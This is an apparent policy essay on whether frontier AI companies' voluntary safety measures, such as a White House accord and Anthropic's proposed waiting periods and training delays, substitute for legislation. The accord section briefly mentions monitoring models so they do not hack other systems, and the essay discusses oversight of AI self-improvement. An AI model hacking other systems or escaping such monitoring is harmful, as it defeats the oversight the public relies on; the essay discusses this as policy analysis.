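Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the policy it rewrote in February, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. When a company writes the threshold and also decides whether it has crossed it, an outsider like Cotra can't make the company act on her objection.

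### The White House accord

The clearest attempt to substitute voluntary measures for legislation came from the government. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The one-page document commits each company to:

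- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the controls

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. It also gives no one the power to stop a release. In June, Amodei had asked for a government agency with that power.

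Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Critics of voluntary measures fear that officials will draw this conclusion. Zuckerberg said the companies' commitments should give people "more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

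The accord did not necessarily prevent a law. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, so he needed no reassurance to oppose regulation, and the Senate's talks had stalled by the day of the signing. The signatories also wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Better evidence that the accord reassured regulators would be a legislator who stopped supporting mandatory audits because the companies had promised to hire auditors. The White House's 2023 commitments had the opposite effect on Blumenthal, who cited them as a reason to legislate.

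### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei described five principles for a federal law and said that Anthropic had begun to follow them voluntarily. The essay therefore allows a fairly direct comparison between the proposed law and Anthropic's voluntary restraint.

| Principle | What he wants the law to require | What Anthropic does already |
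|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or organisations it licenses, with government power to block a release, or internal training and use | Works with evaluators it chooses |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | Has admitted six METR staff |
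| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei wants regulators to be able to extend the 60-to-90-day wait. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to test a model before it began speeding up work on its successor.

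The rules on internal use matter because Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration that METR measured. A law that applied only when a company sold a model to the public would not have covered those models.

On paper, Amodei is asking for rules that go well beyond Anthropic's own practice. He suggests a waiting period four to six times as long as Anthropic's, and a government veto would take away a decision the company now makes itself. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Stanton, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

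That reasoning also explains why Anthropic waits only 14 days, since a longer wait could put it behind competitors that didn't wait at all. But a company that wanted to look restrained without giving up much would also choose a short wait and recommend a long one, so the gap alone doesn't show whether Amodei is sincere.

His position on a pause is less clear. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June Anthropic had said it would support a pause that enough other companies joined. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Legislators should know whether his objection is mainly practical or would remain even under a verified international agreement to stop.

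### What waiting costs

The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how often a company finishes a new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that completed training between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers have to use the previous model a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they can never use the newest model, because its successor is finished before the wait ends. With a 90-day wait, they are always at least two models behind.

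The longer wait would therefore change how a company works, while the shorter one is mostly an inconvenience. The difference would shrink if few models counted as much more capable than their predecessors, so much would depend on who decided which models did. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even 60 to 90 days is too short. Common Dreams reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in the essay would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

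The training delay looks more expensive. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Punto Informatico reported that Anthropic had by then found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

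But a company that cared only about profit might also postpone training after finding 18,000 problems, because someone could steal a poorly protected model and sell or copy it. Companies also miss their schedules for ordinary reasons, such as late chips, and outsiders can't tell what Anthropic's original schedule was. METR's staff might be able to, and the delay would be better evidence if they confirmed it than it is with only Amodei's description.

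Six weeks is also a small loss compared with the gain from the acceleration. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of a year but improved its models at twice the old rate for the other 46, it would make as much progress that year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The loss is probably smaller than six weeks, since its researchers can keep improving existing models in the meantime.

Customers saw no sign of a slowdown in November. Anthropic released its newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they planned to slow their work but not stop it. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Other news may have moved them, but shareholders evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

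Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) treats the restraint as a disguise for self-interest and repeats a joke retitling the September essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". Self-interest is a poor explanation for the training delay, because delaying its own model gives Anthropic's competitors time to catch up. It is a better explanation for the proposed law, depending on how Congress wrote the details.

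On 30 November, Altman and Brockman promised to give up superintelligence rather than human control. This promise requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until the company believes it has to choose between the two.

### Too weak, or a way to forestall a law

The November essay partly addresses Ro Khanna's complaint that the September proposals fell short. Amodei now proposes a specific limit on self-improvement and would keep companies liable for harm. But he would slow self-improvement, whereas Khanna would prohibit it.

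Ramos, who suspected that the September proposals might be meant to forestall regulation, also asked how companies would select their embedded evaluators. So far the companies have chosen their own, which supports her concern. She wanted any call for a slowdown to come from the government, because that would dispel the mistrust that an industry initiative creates. In the November essay, Amodei asked for government testing, a government veto and freedom for states to go further, which is some evidence against her suspicion about motives.

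A weak law could also protect the companies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one might lead to "safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval. Zvi has a related worry about risk assessments. He says Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy separate, and he expects that a company determined to game a reporting rule could do so.

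The strongest evidence against taking Amodei's requests at face value comes from Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, called the November essay very good but said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that did none of what Amodei now proposes. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. It appears to be the same draft that David Sacks attacked for being too strict. Bullock said people at Anthropic now call the bill a mistake, an explanation he doesn't find plausible.

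If Bullock is right about the draft, Anthropic asked for less when it was promoting a bill than Amodei did in an essay six weeks later. The midterm elections took place in between, and Amodei may have asked for more because Congress was more willing to grant it. He may also have expected Trump to veto any strict bill, which would have made it safe to ask for one. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggests holding him to that promise by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
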